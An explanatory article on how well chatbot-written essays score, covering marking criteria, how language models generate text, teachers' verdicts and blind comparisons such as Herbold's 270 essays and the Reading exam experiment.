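# The quality of student essays written by chatbots

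## What an essay is marked on and how a chatbot writes one

Chatbots are programs that answer typed requests in ordinary language. Since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT for free, students with an internet connection have been able to get a complete essay from a chatbot in seconds. Many teachers who read these essays complained that they lacked an argument, had generic content, and gave invented references or none at all. Yet chatbot essays scored higher than students' essays in several comparisons, including some in which the markers did not know which essays a machine had written.

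Part of the disagreement comes from the word "quality". A single mark covers the argument, the reading behind it and the prose, and an essay can do well on one and badly on another.

### What teachers ask of an essay

Most university essay tasks call for an argument, even when the wording suggests a summary. The Harvard College Writing Center's *Strategies for Essay Writing* gives the example of a task to "discuss" several proposals for reaching carbon neutrality by 2050. The instructor probably wants a claim about the proposals, such as how their outcomes would differ or what they all overlook, rather than a summary of each one.

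That claim is the thesis, and it has to be specific enough for a reasonable reader to dispute. Harvey, in *Elements of the Academic Essay*, asks for a thesis that is "true but arguable", meaning one alternative among several, and limited enough to defend in a short text with the evidence at hand. The Harvard tutors illustrate this with sample theses about "The Case Against Perfection", Michael Sandel's article on genetic engineering. One is that Sandel fears a loss of humility and solidarity, which is accurate but only summarises the article. Another is that he fails to consider all the relevant issues, which is arguable but doesn't specify the issues. In the version the tutors approve of, the student grants Sandel's worry about our urge to remake ourselves but doubts that we can always tell medical necessity from enhancement. A reader could dispute this, and the student can defend it with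 evidence from the article.

A thesis needs reasons, and the reasons need evidence. The *Written Communication VALUE Rubric*, a scoring guide from the Association of American Colleges and Universities (AAC&U), defines evidence as source material that extends the writer's ideas in a purposeful way, so a quotation added only for decoration doesn't count. The writer has to answer objections as well as give supporting evidence. The Harvard College Writing Center's *Counterargument* explains that a thesis is worth defending only because some readers will not find it obviously correct.

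Essays are also marked on research, so the student should have read relevant work and should give references precise enough for a reader to look up. Most lists of criteria put structure and language last. The essay should pose its question and state its thesis early, and each paragraph should advance the argument. The Harvard tutors warn against opening with generalities such as "since the dawn of time", because they give no information about the essay's topic.

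Teachers set essays so that students will think a problem through, and they have traditionally treated the finished essay as a sign that the thinking took place. In *Assessing students' academic writing when AI can produce a first draft* (Times Higher Education, 2026), Igor B. Martins of Lund University starts from the premise that finished text is no longer a reliable sign even that a student can write structured formal prose.

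### Marking criteria and degree classes

Universities write these expectations down as marking criteria, or a rubric, which lists the qualities an essay is scored on and usually describes each quality at each level. The University of Edinburgh's *Marking criteria* for coursework in social and political science are typical and have three headings: argument, comprehension and writing.

British universities mark out of 100 and sort the results into degree classes. The usual boundaries are given in *Grade System*, from the University of Reading, where the best-known blind test of chatbot answers took place. The table sets the classes beside a shortened version of the Edinburgh descriptions. Edinburgh subdivides the top and bottom classes, so the entries for a first and a fail describe work marked 70–79 and 30–39.

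| Class | Mark | Argument | Comprehension | Writing and referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70–100 | Focused, convincing and conceptually sophisticated | Insightful reading that goes beyond summary | Clear and precise prose; thorough references |
| Upper second (2:1) | 60–69 | Generally convincing, with some limits in the reasoning | Mostly correct and fairly detailed; some gaps | Clear for the most part; a few errors in references |
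| Lower second (2:2) | 50–59 | A reasonable answer, possibly generic; thin support | Adequate but descriptive; may misrepresent key texts | Some vague passages and frequent small mistakes |
| Third | 40–49 | Weakly supported, partly speculative | Approximate, with major misunderstandings | Hard to follow; significant errors in references |
| Fail | 0–39 | Fragmentary or incoherent | Vague familiarity, little sign of reading | Very hard to follow; references partial or missing |

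Smith's *Understanding university grades in the UK* describes marks of 90 and above as rare and marks between 50 and 70 as normal; 40 is typically the pass mark. Of 2023/24 graduates, 29% took a first, 48% an upper second, 20% a lower second and 3% a third. A degree class is a weighted average over many pieces of work, but markers use the same ranges for a single essay. An essay marked 62 is therefore respectable and falls in the upper-second range, where about half of all graduates end up.

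Edinburgh uses the word "generic" in its description of work in the 50s. If an essay makes a generic argument in spotless prose, its argument belongs in the 50s but its writing could belong in the 70s. The final mark then depends on the marker, and some departments expressly let strengths compensate for weaknesses, as Plymouth Psychology does in its *Marking Criteria*.

Edinburgh marks referencing under writing, where the descriptions cover how thoroughly and correctly a student attributes sources. Misrepresenting a text counts against comprehension. None of the descriptions mentions references to works that do not exist, presumably because nobody expected the problem. A marker who follows the descriptions exactly and does not check the sources could give credit for an invented reference because it is neatly formatted.

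Departments also differ in how much argument they want for a given mark. The University of Warwick's *Research essay marking criteria* require only "some attempt at the construction of an argument" for a mark of 62 to 68, together with some convincing analysis and strong engagement with critical reading. Royal Holloway's *SMLLC Marking and Assessment Criteria for Written Non-Language Work* require an essay marked 82 or more to compare and evaluate competing lines of argument while building its own. A chatbot essay could plausibly meet Warwick's description but fall well short of Royal Holloway's.

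### How a language model produces text

A chatbot runs on a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers build the model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of advanced AI, calls the first stage pre-training. Developers feed the model an immense collection of text, largely from the internet, for weeks or months. Whenever the model predicts wrongly, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. To predict academic prose well, the model has to learn grammar, the usual structure of an essay, and much of what people commonly write about Hamlet or the causes of the First World War.

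The model then takes all the text so far and gives each possible next piece (a word or part of a word) a probability. The software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The process doesn't include looking anything up. The model produces an author's name or a journal title in the same way as any other words, which is how it comes to invent references. The software's choice usually involves some chance, so the same request produces a different essay each time.

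A model with only this training is a poor assistant because it continues text, so it might follow an essay question with three more essay questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed how OpenAI dealt with this in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, and hired 40 contractors.

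1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model then practised on about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and training pushed the language model towards answers with higher scores.

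The contractors preferred the result to plain GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, so the gain came from the training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of early 2023, was also trained on human rankings.

This training matters for essays because it aimed at the approval of raters who were not teachers applying marking criteria. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. They also report remaining faults, including made-up facts and long, hedging answers to simple questions. It would be unsurprising if a program trained this way wrote smoothly and committed itself to very little, but that is a guess from the method, which only marked essays can settle.

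Many newer systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer and use more computing power to do it. They can use these steps to try out a thesis or an outline before starting the essay. GPT-3.5, the model in the early studies, began writing the essay without this step.

### Three ways of working

The prompt is the instruction and any materials that the user gives the chatbot. Its contents greatly affect the essay, and so do the tools the chatbot can use.

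The simplest method is a bare prompt, in which the user pastes in the essay question, perhaps with a word count, and uses the response as it is. The model can draw only on what it learned in training. For GPT-3.5, that meant sources dated up to September 2021. It could not access the course reading list or check references.

A more careful user might include the lecture notes, two of the assigned articles and the marking criteria in the prompt, then ask for a sharper thesis or a reply to an objection over several rounds. The model can then draw on the supplied text, which reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT added made-up information 21% of the time on tasks such as summaries, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, compared with 41% for plain GPT-3. Newer models may well do better.

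A chatbot can also search the web, because a product like ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. With search switched on, it can find and cite real pages, though an essay can still attribute a claim to a real work that does not contain it. Some chatbots have a deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. By late 2026 the product can do more of the student's routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can research a subject online and draft summaries in the user's own document editor.

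A low mark for an essay from a bare prompt is therefore a poor guide to what a student with the reading list and an hour to spare could get. It is just as hard to predict from a high mark for a heavily revised essay how well a student would do by only pasting in the question.

### Chatbot essays and assisted essays

A chatbot essay is one that a chatbot wrote entirely, while an assisted essay is one that a student wrote with some help from a chatbot. The distinction is clear in principle, but assisted essays vary widely, as Brady, Kuvalja and colleagues (2024) found in *Does ChatGPT make the grade?* when they closely observed how such essays are written.

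In March 2023, researchers paid three undergraduates to write two essays each with ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The task was a coursework report of 1,500 to 2,000 words from a Cambridge qualification that pupils usually take at 15 or 16. The researchers then ran software on the essays and chat logs to measure how much of each essay copied or paraphrased the chatbot's output. The figures were 70% and 64% for the student they call Kim, 44% and 41% for Charly, and 7% and 4% for Ronnie.

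Despite this, the students worked in much the same order. They asked a general question to orient themselves, then specific ones, occasionally checked an answer, planned a structure and wrote the essay. Charly collected 22 pages of chatbot output before starting on a structure. Kim, who copied the most, still spent four hours on an essay, much of it selecting and combining material. The step they skipped most often was checking, which Kim put down to lack of time and to answers that came without sources.

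Ronnie's case shows the limits of the percentages. Ronnie first decided to argue that capital punishment is unethical, then used ChatGPT to find supporting material. Ronnie then searched Google Scholar for publications that seemed to match what the chatbot had written, and cited those. A good part of the information came from the chatbot but almost none of the wording did, so a marker would see an essay in a student's own words with real sources.

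A mark for an essay written with a chatbot's help is hard to interpret because it partly reflects the student's own work. Three paid volunteers were told to use ChatGPT and given two days. One of them, Charly, complained that ChatGPT's attempts at a conclusion were very poor because it "doesn't come to a conclusion", and had to supply the missing judgement. Three people working under these conditions cannot show what students in general do. Marks for essays written by a chatbot alone are better evidence of what the chatbot can do, provided that nobody has edited the text without saying so.

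### Why a result belongs to a model, a prompt and a date

ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has changed the model inside it many times. In Brady and colleagues' study, two of the six ChatGPT essays came from GPT-4 and four from GPT-3.5. Developers also update their systems after release. A finding that ChatGPT writes weak introductions is therefore incomplete without the model, the prompt and the month in which the essays were generated.

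The best-known graded comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, and models have advanced a lot since then. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests of AI ability into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale for comparing models from different years. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are older than both. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, came out more than a year after GPT-5. New versions also come out often. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate ranking, listed GPT-6.2 Astra second and recorded Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon.

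It is uncertain how much of this carries over to essays. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning systems have made significant progress in fields such as mathematics and logic puzzles, where someone can verify each step, and one of the newer training methods rewards a model for demonstrably correct answers. A thesis about Sandel can't be checked in that way. The newer models almost certainly write better essays than GPT-3.5 did, but a gain on a capability index can't be converted into marks out of 100.

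## Teachers' verdicts on chatbot essays

Teachers began grading chatbot essays within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Most of the early graders had typed in the question themselves, so they knew a machine had written the answer, and many gave it a poor mark. A few months later, researchers hid from graders who had written the essays, and the marks were much higher. But the tasks in these blind comparisons were also easier, so knowledge of the author can't explain the whole gap.

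### Open verdicts from 2022 and 2023

The most detailed early verdict is *Chatbot's essay doesn't make the grade*, an opinion column by Ellwanger, a professor who teaches college writing. He used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from late 2022 that is closely related to the one behind the first ChatGPT. He asked it for a college essay of about 1,500 words arguing that feminism makes women less happy, with at least five secondary sources.

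The chatbot wrote the essay in about five seconds, and Ellwanger found no grammatical errors in it. Its structure reminded him of a boxed cake mix. It had an introduction with a thesis, four paragraphs each arguing one way that feminism causes unhappiness, and a conclusion. Nearly every paragraph opened with a stock transition like "Furthermore" or "In addition". He gave the writing a B-. He gave the argument a D or an F because the essay summarized its sources' claims and added no reasoning. The essay was also under 600 words, which he thought would justify an automatic F, and one of its five sources was only a quotation found in another.

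Some of these faults came from how he used the model. He supplied the thesis himself, so the test could not show whether the model would have found one. He also never asked for the missing 900 words, which a student could have got with another prompt.

The complaint about argument is harder to dismiss, and other teachers made it too. In Business Insider's *Cheating on your college essay with ChatGPT won't get you good grades* (2022), Stuart Selber, who teaches English at Penn State, said ChatGPT's writing might seem good in an abstract way. But he thought it struggled to make an original argument, deal with precise or local issues, and question other people's arguments instead of just citing them. Selber didn't grade an essay, but he saw no hope of high grades for work written entirely by ChatGPT. Jacqueline Antonovich, a historian at Muhlenberg College, tried one of her midterm questions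 on ChatGPT and said the result would earn an F, or an F- if that were possible.

Teachers who found ChatGPT essays in submitted work often noticed errors of content first. Darren Hick, a philosopher at Furman University, told Vice about an essay on Hume and the paradox of horror that was clear and confident but wrong. He said it would have looked good if he had known the material less well. An anonymous professor received an essay on the theorist Judith Butler that made very little sense as a whole, although its individual sentences did. The historian Bret Devereaux complained of bland platitudes, and in *On ChatGPT* (2023), a post on his blog ACOUP, he argued that the chatbot was, or ought to be, "basically useless" for college assignments.

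Not everyone was so harsh. According to Gizmodo, even Hick said that ChatGPT wrote like "a very smart 12th-grader", and that level isn't far from a first-year university student's. Tangermann's *Professors Alarmed by New AI That Writes Essays*, published around the time of the launch, quoted a professor who would have given ChatGPT's answer a good grade. In Times Higher Education's *Have chatbots killed the student essay?*, a law lecturer recalls marking a ChatGPT essay on YouTube and giving it "an unremarkable 2:1" (an upper second). The lecturer called it a "herd answer" and thought it was hard to detect because it was so forgettable.

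Perhaps the most useful of the open verdicts are two from one teacher. In *How ChatGPT changed my plans for the fall*, published in July 2023, Robin (2023) described asking his daughter to put his take-home questions to ChatGPT. The questions were for courses on American political thought and on politics and literature, and he took some pride in how unusual they were. The first answers had good structure and purposeful transitions, but they lacked a clear thesis, explained things that needed no explaining, brought in texts the class had not read, and made basic errors about the texts, such as mistaking their genre. He would have given them a C or lower.

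Robin's daughter then added more detail to the prompts. The essays became more specific and pointed, and they answered the question. Robin concluded that a student could easily get excellent work this way. He knew in both rounds that a machine was writing, so his knowing this can't explain the change, though the more detailed prompts can. Ellwanger and Antonovich each describe a single request, so their grades apply to using a chatbot with the least effort.

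### A class that graded its own chatbot essays

Some teachers had their students grade the essays. S. Scott Graham did this before ChatGPT existed, with undergraduates in a course on rhetoric and algorithms. After reviewing the 22 essays they made, he told readers of Inside Higher Ed that such essays were nothing to worry about and probably would not be for some time. In the passage that Jerz (2022) quotes, Graham reports that the students quickly saw that the essays were substandard, and that those used to top grades hated to hand them in. Some essays mentioned professors and student organisations that did not exist.

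Chris Howell, who taught religious studies at Elon University, ran a larger version in 2023 after noticing more and more chatbot-like prose in his students' papers (Marketplace, *What happened when an entire class of college students had ChatGPT write*, 2023). Every student gave ChatGPT the same prompt and graded the resulting essay as a professor would, leaving at least five comments. They also had to say whether the essay cited invented sources or misused real ones.

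All 63 essays contained made-up information, which surprised even Howell. One student, Cal Baker, found a real title credited to the wrong author and an article that seemed not to exist. Baker gave the essay a failing grade. Fayrah Stylianopoulos gave hers a D because she didn't have the heart to fail it. She complained that it kept repeating the words of the prompt and looked for a right answer instead of forming an opinion. Marketplace reports no other grades.

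The count of 63 out of 63 is better evidence than the two grades, because whether a source exists doesn't depend on the grader's taste. But it covers only one task, repeated 63 times with ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023. The students who gave the grades had been told to look for faults, in an exercise that Howell hoped would discourage them from relying too much on chatbots.

### How knowing the author could affect a mark

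A marker who knows that a machine wrote an essay may read it less charitably. Ellwanger closes his column by saying that good writing reflects the writer's soul and that the model has none, which he couldn't have learned from the text. Teachers who worry about cheating also have a reason to announce that chatbot essays earn an F. Knowing could also make a marker more lenient, since somebody amazed that a program can write an essay at all might forgive a thin argument.

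These verdicts don't show how much believing that a chatbot wrote the essays affected the teachers' judgments. Measuring that would require a second group of teachers to mark the same essays believing that students had written them. The factual complaints are more reliable than the overall grades, because an invented source or 900 missing words is a fault no matter who wrote the essay.

The chatbot essays that teachers caught in submitted work may not be representative, because good ones might have passed as students' work. Hick noticed his because it was wrong. Vice raised the possibility that a good essay would go undetected, but thought it unlikely in most cases unless the student had done a lot of tinkering.

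In an informal experiment for Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard*, a student who had just finished the first year at Harvard asked seven instructors to grade essays for their own courses. The student told them that each essay might be the student's or an AI's, but GPT-4 had written them all. The student joined several responses together to reach the required length, made no other changes, and asked the graders to ignore the lack of citations. The grades were three As, an A-, a B, a B- and a Pass, an average of 3.57 out of 4.

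Most of these graders liked the prose but were somewhat less impressed by the content. The B went to a Spanish letter, partly because it had "no analysis". Steven Levitsky, who teaches Latin American politics, gave the B- to an essay on the causes of presidential crises. He wrote that it ignored the arguments in favour of presidential systems and left out economic factors completely. So graders who were unsure of the author still criticised the argument, but the result was a B- instead of an F. Harvard's generous grading probably explains some of the difference, a point conceded in Slow Boring, and so does the waiver on citations, since the essays at Elon failed because of their citations. An instructor who suspects a machine but might be reading a real student's work also has good reason to be lenient. At the University of Reading, where markers had no warning, ChatGPT's exam answers did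 as well as students' answers or better, according to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*.

### Herbold's comparison of 270 essays

*A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Passau in Germany, is the largest criterion-by-criterion comparison. It covers three essays on each of 90 general topics, such as whether schools should teach students to compete or to cooperate. One essay on each topic came from Essay Forum, a website where learners of English post their writing for feedback. The other two came from the 22 March 2023 versions of ChatGPT, one using GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. The prompt asked only for an essay of "about 200 words" on the topic.

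The raters were secondary-school teachers, nearly all from grammar schools, who had signed up for a two-hour online training session on ChatGPT. About 45 minutes into the session, each teacher had half an hour to rate six randomly chosen essays, or about five minutes per essay. The researchers did not reveal who had written each essay until the teacher had rated all six. But the teachers knew the purpose of the research and where the texts came from, so they must have expected some chatbot essays.

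In all, 111 teachers scored essays on seven criteria, each from 0 to 6, following guidelines from the education ministry of Lower Saxony. Herbold and colleagues report 658 ratings, although their breakdowns by teacher and by essay both add up to 656. Nearly every essay got two or three ratings. The table gives the mean scores.

| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
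| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Complexity | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.60 |
| Vocabulary and text linking | 3.78 | 4.41 | 4.81 |
| Language constructs | 3.80 | 4.47 | 4.73 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

Both models scored higher than the students on every criterion, by statistically significant margins. GPT-4's overall lead was about one point and GPT-3.5's about two thirds of a point. Cohen's *d* measures the size of such effects by dividing the difference between two groups' mean scores by the spread of their scores; by convention, 0.8 or more is large. For logic, *d* was 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and 1.20 for GPT-4. The largest effects, 1.15 and 1.43, were for language mastery, which covers grammatical correctness. GPT-4 had a higher mean than GPT-3.5 on every criterion, but the difference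 was significant only for logic, complexity and vocabulary.

On the logic scale, a 3 meant errors in the logical structure, a 4 a mostly logical structure, a 5 a consistent structure with sound reasoning, and a 6 "profound reasoning". The average student essay scored between 3 and 4, and the average GPT-4 essay between 4 and 5. The scores overlapped a good deal. On a rough calculation from the published means and spreads, a randomly chosen logic rating of a student essay would be higher than one of a GPT-4 essay a little over a quarter of the time.

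Grammar did not directly decide the result, even though four of the seven criteria concern language. On the other three criteria, the average is 3.55 for students, 4.14 for GPT-3.5 and 4.47 for GPT-4, which leaves the order unchanged and GPT-4's lead only slightly smaller. These scores don't rule out the possibility that fluent prose made the reasoning look better than it was.

The team also analysed the essays' language by computer. One measure of vocabulary is roughly how far a text runs before its words become repetitive. Students scored 96 on it, GPT-3.5 76 and GPT-4 109. Both models wrote sentences with more clauses than the students did and used more nouns built from verbs, such as "development", which are typical of academic prose. Phrases like "I think" and "in my opinion" were uncommon in the students' essays and almost absent from GPT-4's. GPT-4 also used fewer words such as "should"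 and "might", scoring 6.1 against the students' 10.8. All the chatbot essays began their last section with "In conclusion".

Stock transitions had annoyed Ellwanger, but GPT-4 used fewer linking words than the students (0.36 against 0.57 on the team's measure). He may have noticed the transitions because they began nearly every paragraph. Essays with more linking words got slightly lower marks for logic. Herbold and colleagues attributed this to the chatbots giving each argument its own paragraph, which reduced the need for linking words, but the correlation (-0.14) was too weak to support much of an explanation.

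### What Herbold's result can support

The October 2023 journal article reports the same means as the April preprint, *AI, write an essay for me*, but the team interprets them more cautiously in the article. The preprint reports no correlation between the teachers' own English and the marks they gave, while the article reports weak positive correlations. The article adds that the gap might be smaller for native speakers and for writers with more education.

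The student essays are the weakest part of the comparison. The students were non-native speakers writing ungraded practice essays on a forum. Herbold and colleagues argue that these essays were probably better than average for non-native writers, since native speakers had helped to revise them, but the sample essay in the preprint doesn't look revised. Its writer explains "how to become more excellence to gain the victory" and once writes "competition" while clearly meaning "cooperation". The researchers also see no strong reason why native speakers should have better arguments. That may be true of the ideas, but someone struggling with a foreign language has less attention left for organising them. The chatbots had no advantage in length, as their essays averaged about 250 words against the students' 339.

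The task also suited a chatbot because it left little room for the fault found in all 63 Elon essays. A 250-word essay on competition and cooperation required no reading, and none of the level descriptions mentions sources. The researchers conclude that invented content was not a problem in this setting, though they admit that the raters may have missed subtle cases.

The criteria also did not require an arguable thesis. In the sample essays, the student favours cooperation in primary school and gives the example of an Olympic athlete, who wins only with the help of a coach and other staff. Both chatbot essays list the merits of each side and recommend a balance. That approach is unlikely to lose marks under these criteria, because "one-sided" appears only in the descriptions of low scores for topic and completeness. One topic out of 90 can't establish a pattern, but it shows how an essay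 could score well here and still lack what the Harvard tutors would call a thesis.

The result is still hard to dismiss. About a hundred experienced teachers, who weren't shown the writers' names, preferred chatbot essays produced from a minimal prompt to those of older school students, for their logic as well as their grammar. This supports a claim about short English opinion essays by learners of the language, but has little bearing on university essays based on assigned reading.

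### Eight scripts in a primary-school assessment

No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, tested ChatGPT in 2023 using comparative judgement, without marking criteria. Judges see pieces of writing in pairs and decide which piece in each pair is better. Different judges see different pairs, and software combines their decisions into one scale.

The usual statistical model gives each script a quality score. If script A has quality *a* and script B has quality *b*, the chance that a judge prefers A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scripts each win half the time, a script one unit better wins about 73% of the time, and one two units better wins about 88%. The software finds the scores that best fit the judges' decisions. This ranks thousands of scripts even though no judge has read more than a small share of them.

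The company was already assessing writing by about 50,000 Year 4 pupils, aged eight or nine, from some 1,100 primary schools. The children had to write about whether to ban mobile phones for under-13s. Staff added a fictitious school with eight pupils, used ChatGPT to write their texts, and had friends and friends' children copy these out by hand, unedited. ChatGPT wrote four of the texts from the same prompt the children had. For the other four, staff changed the prompt, asking for a song in one case and the style of Harry Potter in another.

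No More Marking compared the results with a sample of 14,083 scripts. All four essays from the unaltered prompt finished in the top 7%, and the best two were in the top 1%, within the margin of error of the best script. The song also did very well. For the three chatbot pieces outside the top 7%, the staff had made the prompt unusual or requested errors.

The teachers knew about the experiment and could win a prize for spotting a ChatGPT script. According to No More Marking's *Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?*, 12,595 teachers took part, and 112 of them judged one of the eight ChatGPT scripts. Only two of the 112 flagged one, and both flagged the Harry Potter script. Teachers also flagged children's scripts 105 times. Two of those scripts received four flags each, more than any of ChatGPT's.

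No More Marking concluded that teachers cannot spot a ChatGPT script, which goes a bit too far. More than 12,000 teachers raised only 107 flags between them, which was sensible with just eight ChatGPT scripts hidden among thousands. The test shows that ChatGPT's writing did not stand out, but not how well teachers would do if they were given two scripts and asked which was the machine's. The teachers also didn't know the children, as No More Marking points out, and a class teacher might well notice a sudden change in a pupil's style.

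The high scores are less surprising than they look, because the other essays were written by eight-year-olds. No More Marking acknowledges that ChatGPT reached the ceiling of the task, so the result can't show how much better it could have done. The company also argues that accuracy alone would not have been enough, since judges reward the quality of the whole piece, including style and originality. That is plausible, but judges who only pick a winner don't record their reasons, so their choices don't show whether they preferred the argument or the prose.

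### Marks by skill at Cambridge

The Cambridge study does assess the skills separately, though for assisted essays. Brady and colleagues had examiners mark the undergraduates' six essays from March 2023 and compared them with 164 essays by pupils aged 14 to 16 taking the IGCSE. The assisted essays did well on "information" and "reflection" and poorly on "analysis" and "comparison". In its summary, Cambridge doesn't give the marks or say whether the examiners knew which essays were assisted.

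The pattern resembles the one in the open verdicts, with ChatGPT good at supplying material but poor at using it. Brady and colleagues also listed features of its prose: paragraphs opening with "however" or "moreover", long Latinate words, needless repetition of ideas, and a bland, objective tone like that of generic internet journalism.

Strangely, the undergraduates did worse on analysis than pupils several years younger. The undergraduates had the marking criteria and an example essay, and Brady and colleagues had asked them to aim for a high score. But the topics were unfamiliar and nothing was at stake. In essays written with a chatbot's help, the weak analysis may also be the students' own rather than the chatbot's.

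All three students doubted that an essay written by ChatGPT alone would do well. Charly told Brady and colleagues that just using ChatGPT would get "a very low mark", and Kim said that copying and pasting an essay wouldn't work. Nobody tested this, because none of them handed in an essay written entirely by the chatbot. Herbold's teachers gave good marks to such essays in the same month, but those essays were much shorter and needed no research.

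### Later marks

All three school comparisons used 2023 versions of ChatGPT. In Herbold's comparison, GPT-4 scored a third of a point higher than GPT-3.5 with the same prompt, so present-day models would very probably beat both on that task. We would learn nothing new from repeating the comparison with primary-school children, because the 2023 version had already reached the top of the scale. A newer model could change the results for longer essays that require reading, and the available marks for those come from universities.

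Teachers' verdicts are less dramatic than the blind results from schools. Oates and Johnson (2025), in *ChatGPT in the Classroom*, asked ten master's students in biomedical science at Leeds Beckett University to use ChatGPT to produce an essay on how the COVID-19 pandemic had affected their field. The students first had training in writing prompts and in editing an essay to the right level, so these were assisted essays. Oates and Johnson marked the essays knowing that the students had used ChatGPT. They praised the structure and grammar and found the facts largely accurate, but the marks were close to the students' usual ones, with no overall improvement.

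A chatbot that wrote much better or much worse than these students should have raised or lowered their marks. With only ten volunteers, though, a real difference of several marks could easily go unnoticed. Oates and Johnson also found that the result depended on how each student worked with the chatbot, much as Robin had seen with his daughter's prompts.

*Can I Do Better Than AI* reports a higher mark, 85%, but ChatGPT-4o gave that mark to its own essay, so it doesn't count as a teacher's verdict. The paper compares two literature reviews on the same medical topic. A third-year medical student spent about seven and a half hours on one, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other in 15 minutes from detailed prompts that took it through the review section by section. A mark of 85% is well into the range of a first, though parts of ChatGPT-4o's review lacked depth where the science became complex.

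## Chatbot answers marked blind at university

In the summer of 2023, researchers submitted answers written by GPT-4 to real psychology exams at the University of Reading. The markers were given no hint of this, whereas the teachers who rated essays for Herbold and colleagues had reason to expect some chatbot essays. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports that the markers missed nearly all of the GPT-4 answers and on average gave them higher marks than the students' own.

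### How the Reading experiment worked

Students took the exams at home, with their notes, books and an internet connection. Three of the five modules had short-answer papers, in which students had two and a half hours to answer four out of six questions in up to 200 words each. For the other two, students had eight hours to write a single 1,500-word essay.

The university's technical staff created accounts for 33 invented students, and two of the researchers used these accounts to submit 63 GPT-4 scripts alongside 1,134 real ones. The researchers used a one-sentence prompt containing the exam question, a word count, and a request for references to academic literature without a separate reference list. GPT-4 tended to write too much for the short answers and too little for the essays, so they asked for 160 words for a short answer and 2,000 for an essay. When an essay still came out short,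 they told GPT-4 to continue and joined the two or three pieces without editing them. They discarded no output, and their only changes were basic formatting of the essays and removing the reference lists that GPT-4 occasionally added anyway.

Academic staff and trained PhD students marked the scripts anonymously, and moderators checked a sample. The markers had the usual guidance on misconduct, which was to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true, that mostly covered material from outside the module, or that cited works unrelated to the claim. Nearly all of them knew that students might be using chatbots, but none knew about the experiment.

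The markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of the four. GPT-4's marks were on average just over half a degree class above the students', or a little more than five marks out of 100. Scarfe and colleagues show the median marks for each module only on a graph, but they state in the text which group scored higher in each module and how big the largest gap was.

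| Module | Format | Student scripts | GPT-4 scripts | Flagged | GPT-4's median mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | Above the students' |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | A first, nearly a full class above the students' |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | Above the students' |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | Above the students' |
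| Third year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | Below the students' |

In the four modules where GPT-4 was ahead, its median marks were upper-second or first-class. The comparison of marks leaves out the four flagged scripts. If the markers had also marked these down, leaving them out may have made GPT-4 look slightly better.

The most quoted figure from the experiment is an 83.4% chance that the GPT-4 scripts would outperform the same number of student scripts. For each module, the researchers used a computer to draw as many student scripts at random as there were GPT-4 scripts and compare the two medians, repeating this 100,000 times. GPT-4's median was higher in nearly every draw in four of the modules, but in only 19% of draws in the third-year module. The plain average of the five results is about 83%, so the headline figure seems to give three third-year essays as much weight as 16 first-year scripts.

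The figure also compares groups, so it is not the chance that a chatbot will beat a particular student. A group of 16 scripts with a modest lead will have the higher median almost every time, even if many students scored higher than many of the chatbot's scripts. A more direct measure is the share of student scripts that scored above GPT-4's median for the same module, which was 16%.

### How much of the Reading result is about essays

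Only 17 of the 63 scripts were essays. The other 46 consisted of answers of up to 200 words, which are even shorter than the essays in Herbold's comparison and leave little room to develop an argument or answer an objection.

The best evidence about essays comes from the second-year module. Under real exam conditions, GPT-4's 14 essays there had a higher median mark than the 250 student essays. Nobody suspected any of them, although each was crudely made by joining two or three responses. The sample is small, however, and because the exam offered only three or four questions, several of the essays must have answered the same question from the same prompt. The result also comes from only one psychology module at one university.

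Students did better than GPT-4 in the third-year module. Scarfe and colleagues note that this would fit the idea that GPT-4 struggled with more abstract reasoning, but they are rightly cautious about this interpretation, since there were only three GPT-4 essays. GPT-4 also had some human help with one of them. Students had to find a well-designed object and explain what made its design good, but the researchers chose the object for GPT-4 (a revolving door with push plates) and supplied the picture.

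The exam rules also made one of the chatbot's biggest problems, invented references, harder to detect. The university encouraged students to cite works in the text but did not require a list of references at the end, so markers saw a name and perhaps a year, but no title or journal to look up. A coursework essay with a full bibliography would have given the Reading markers a much better chance of finding invented references, as the students at Elon University did.

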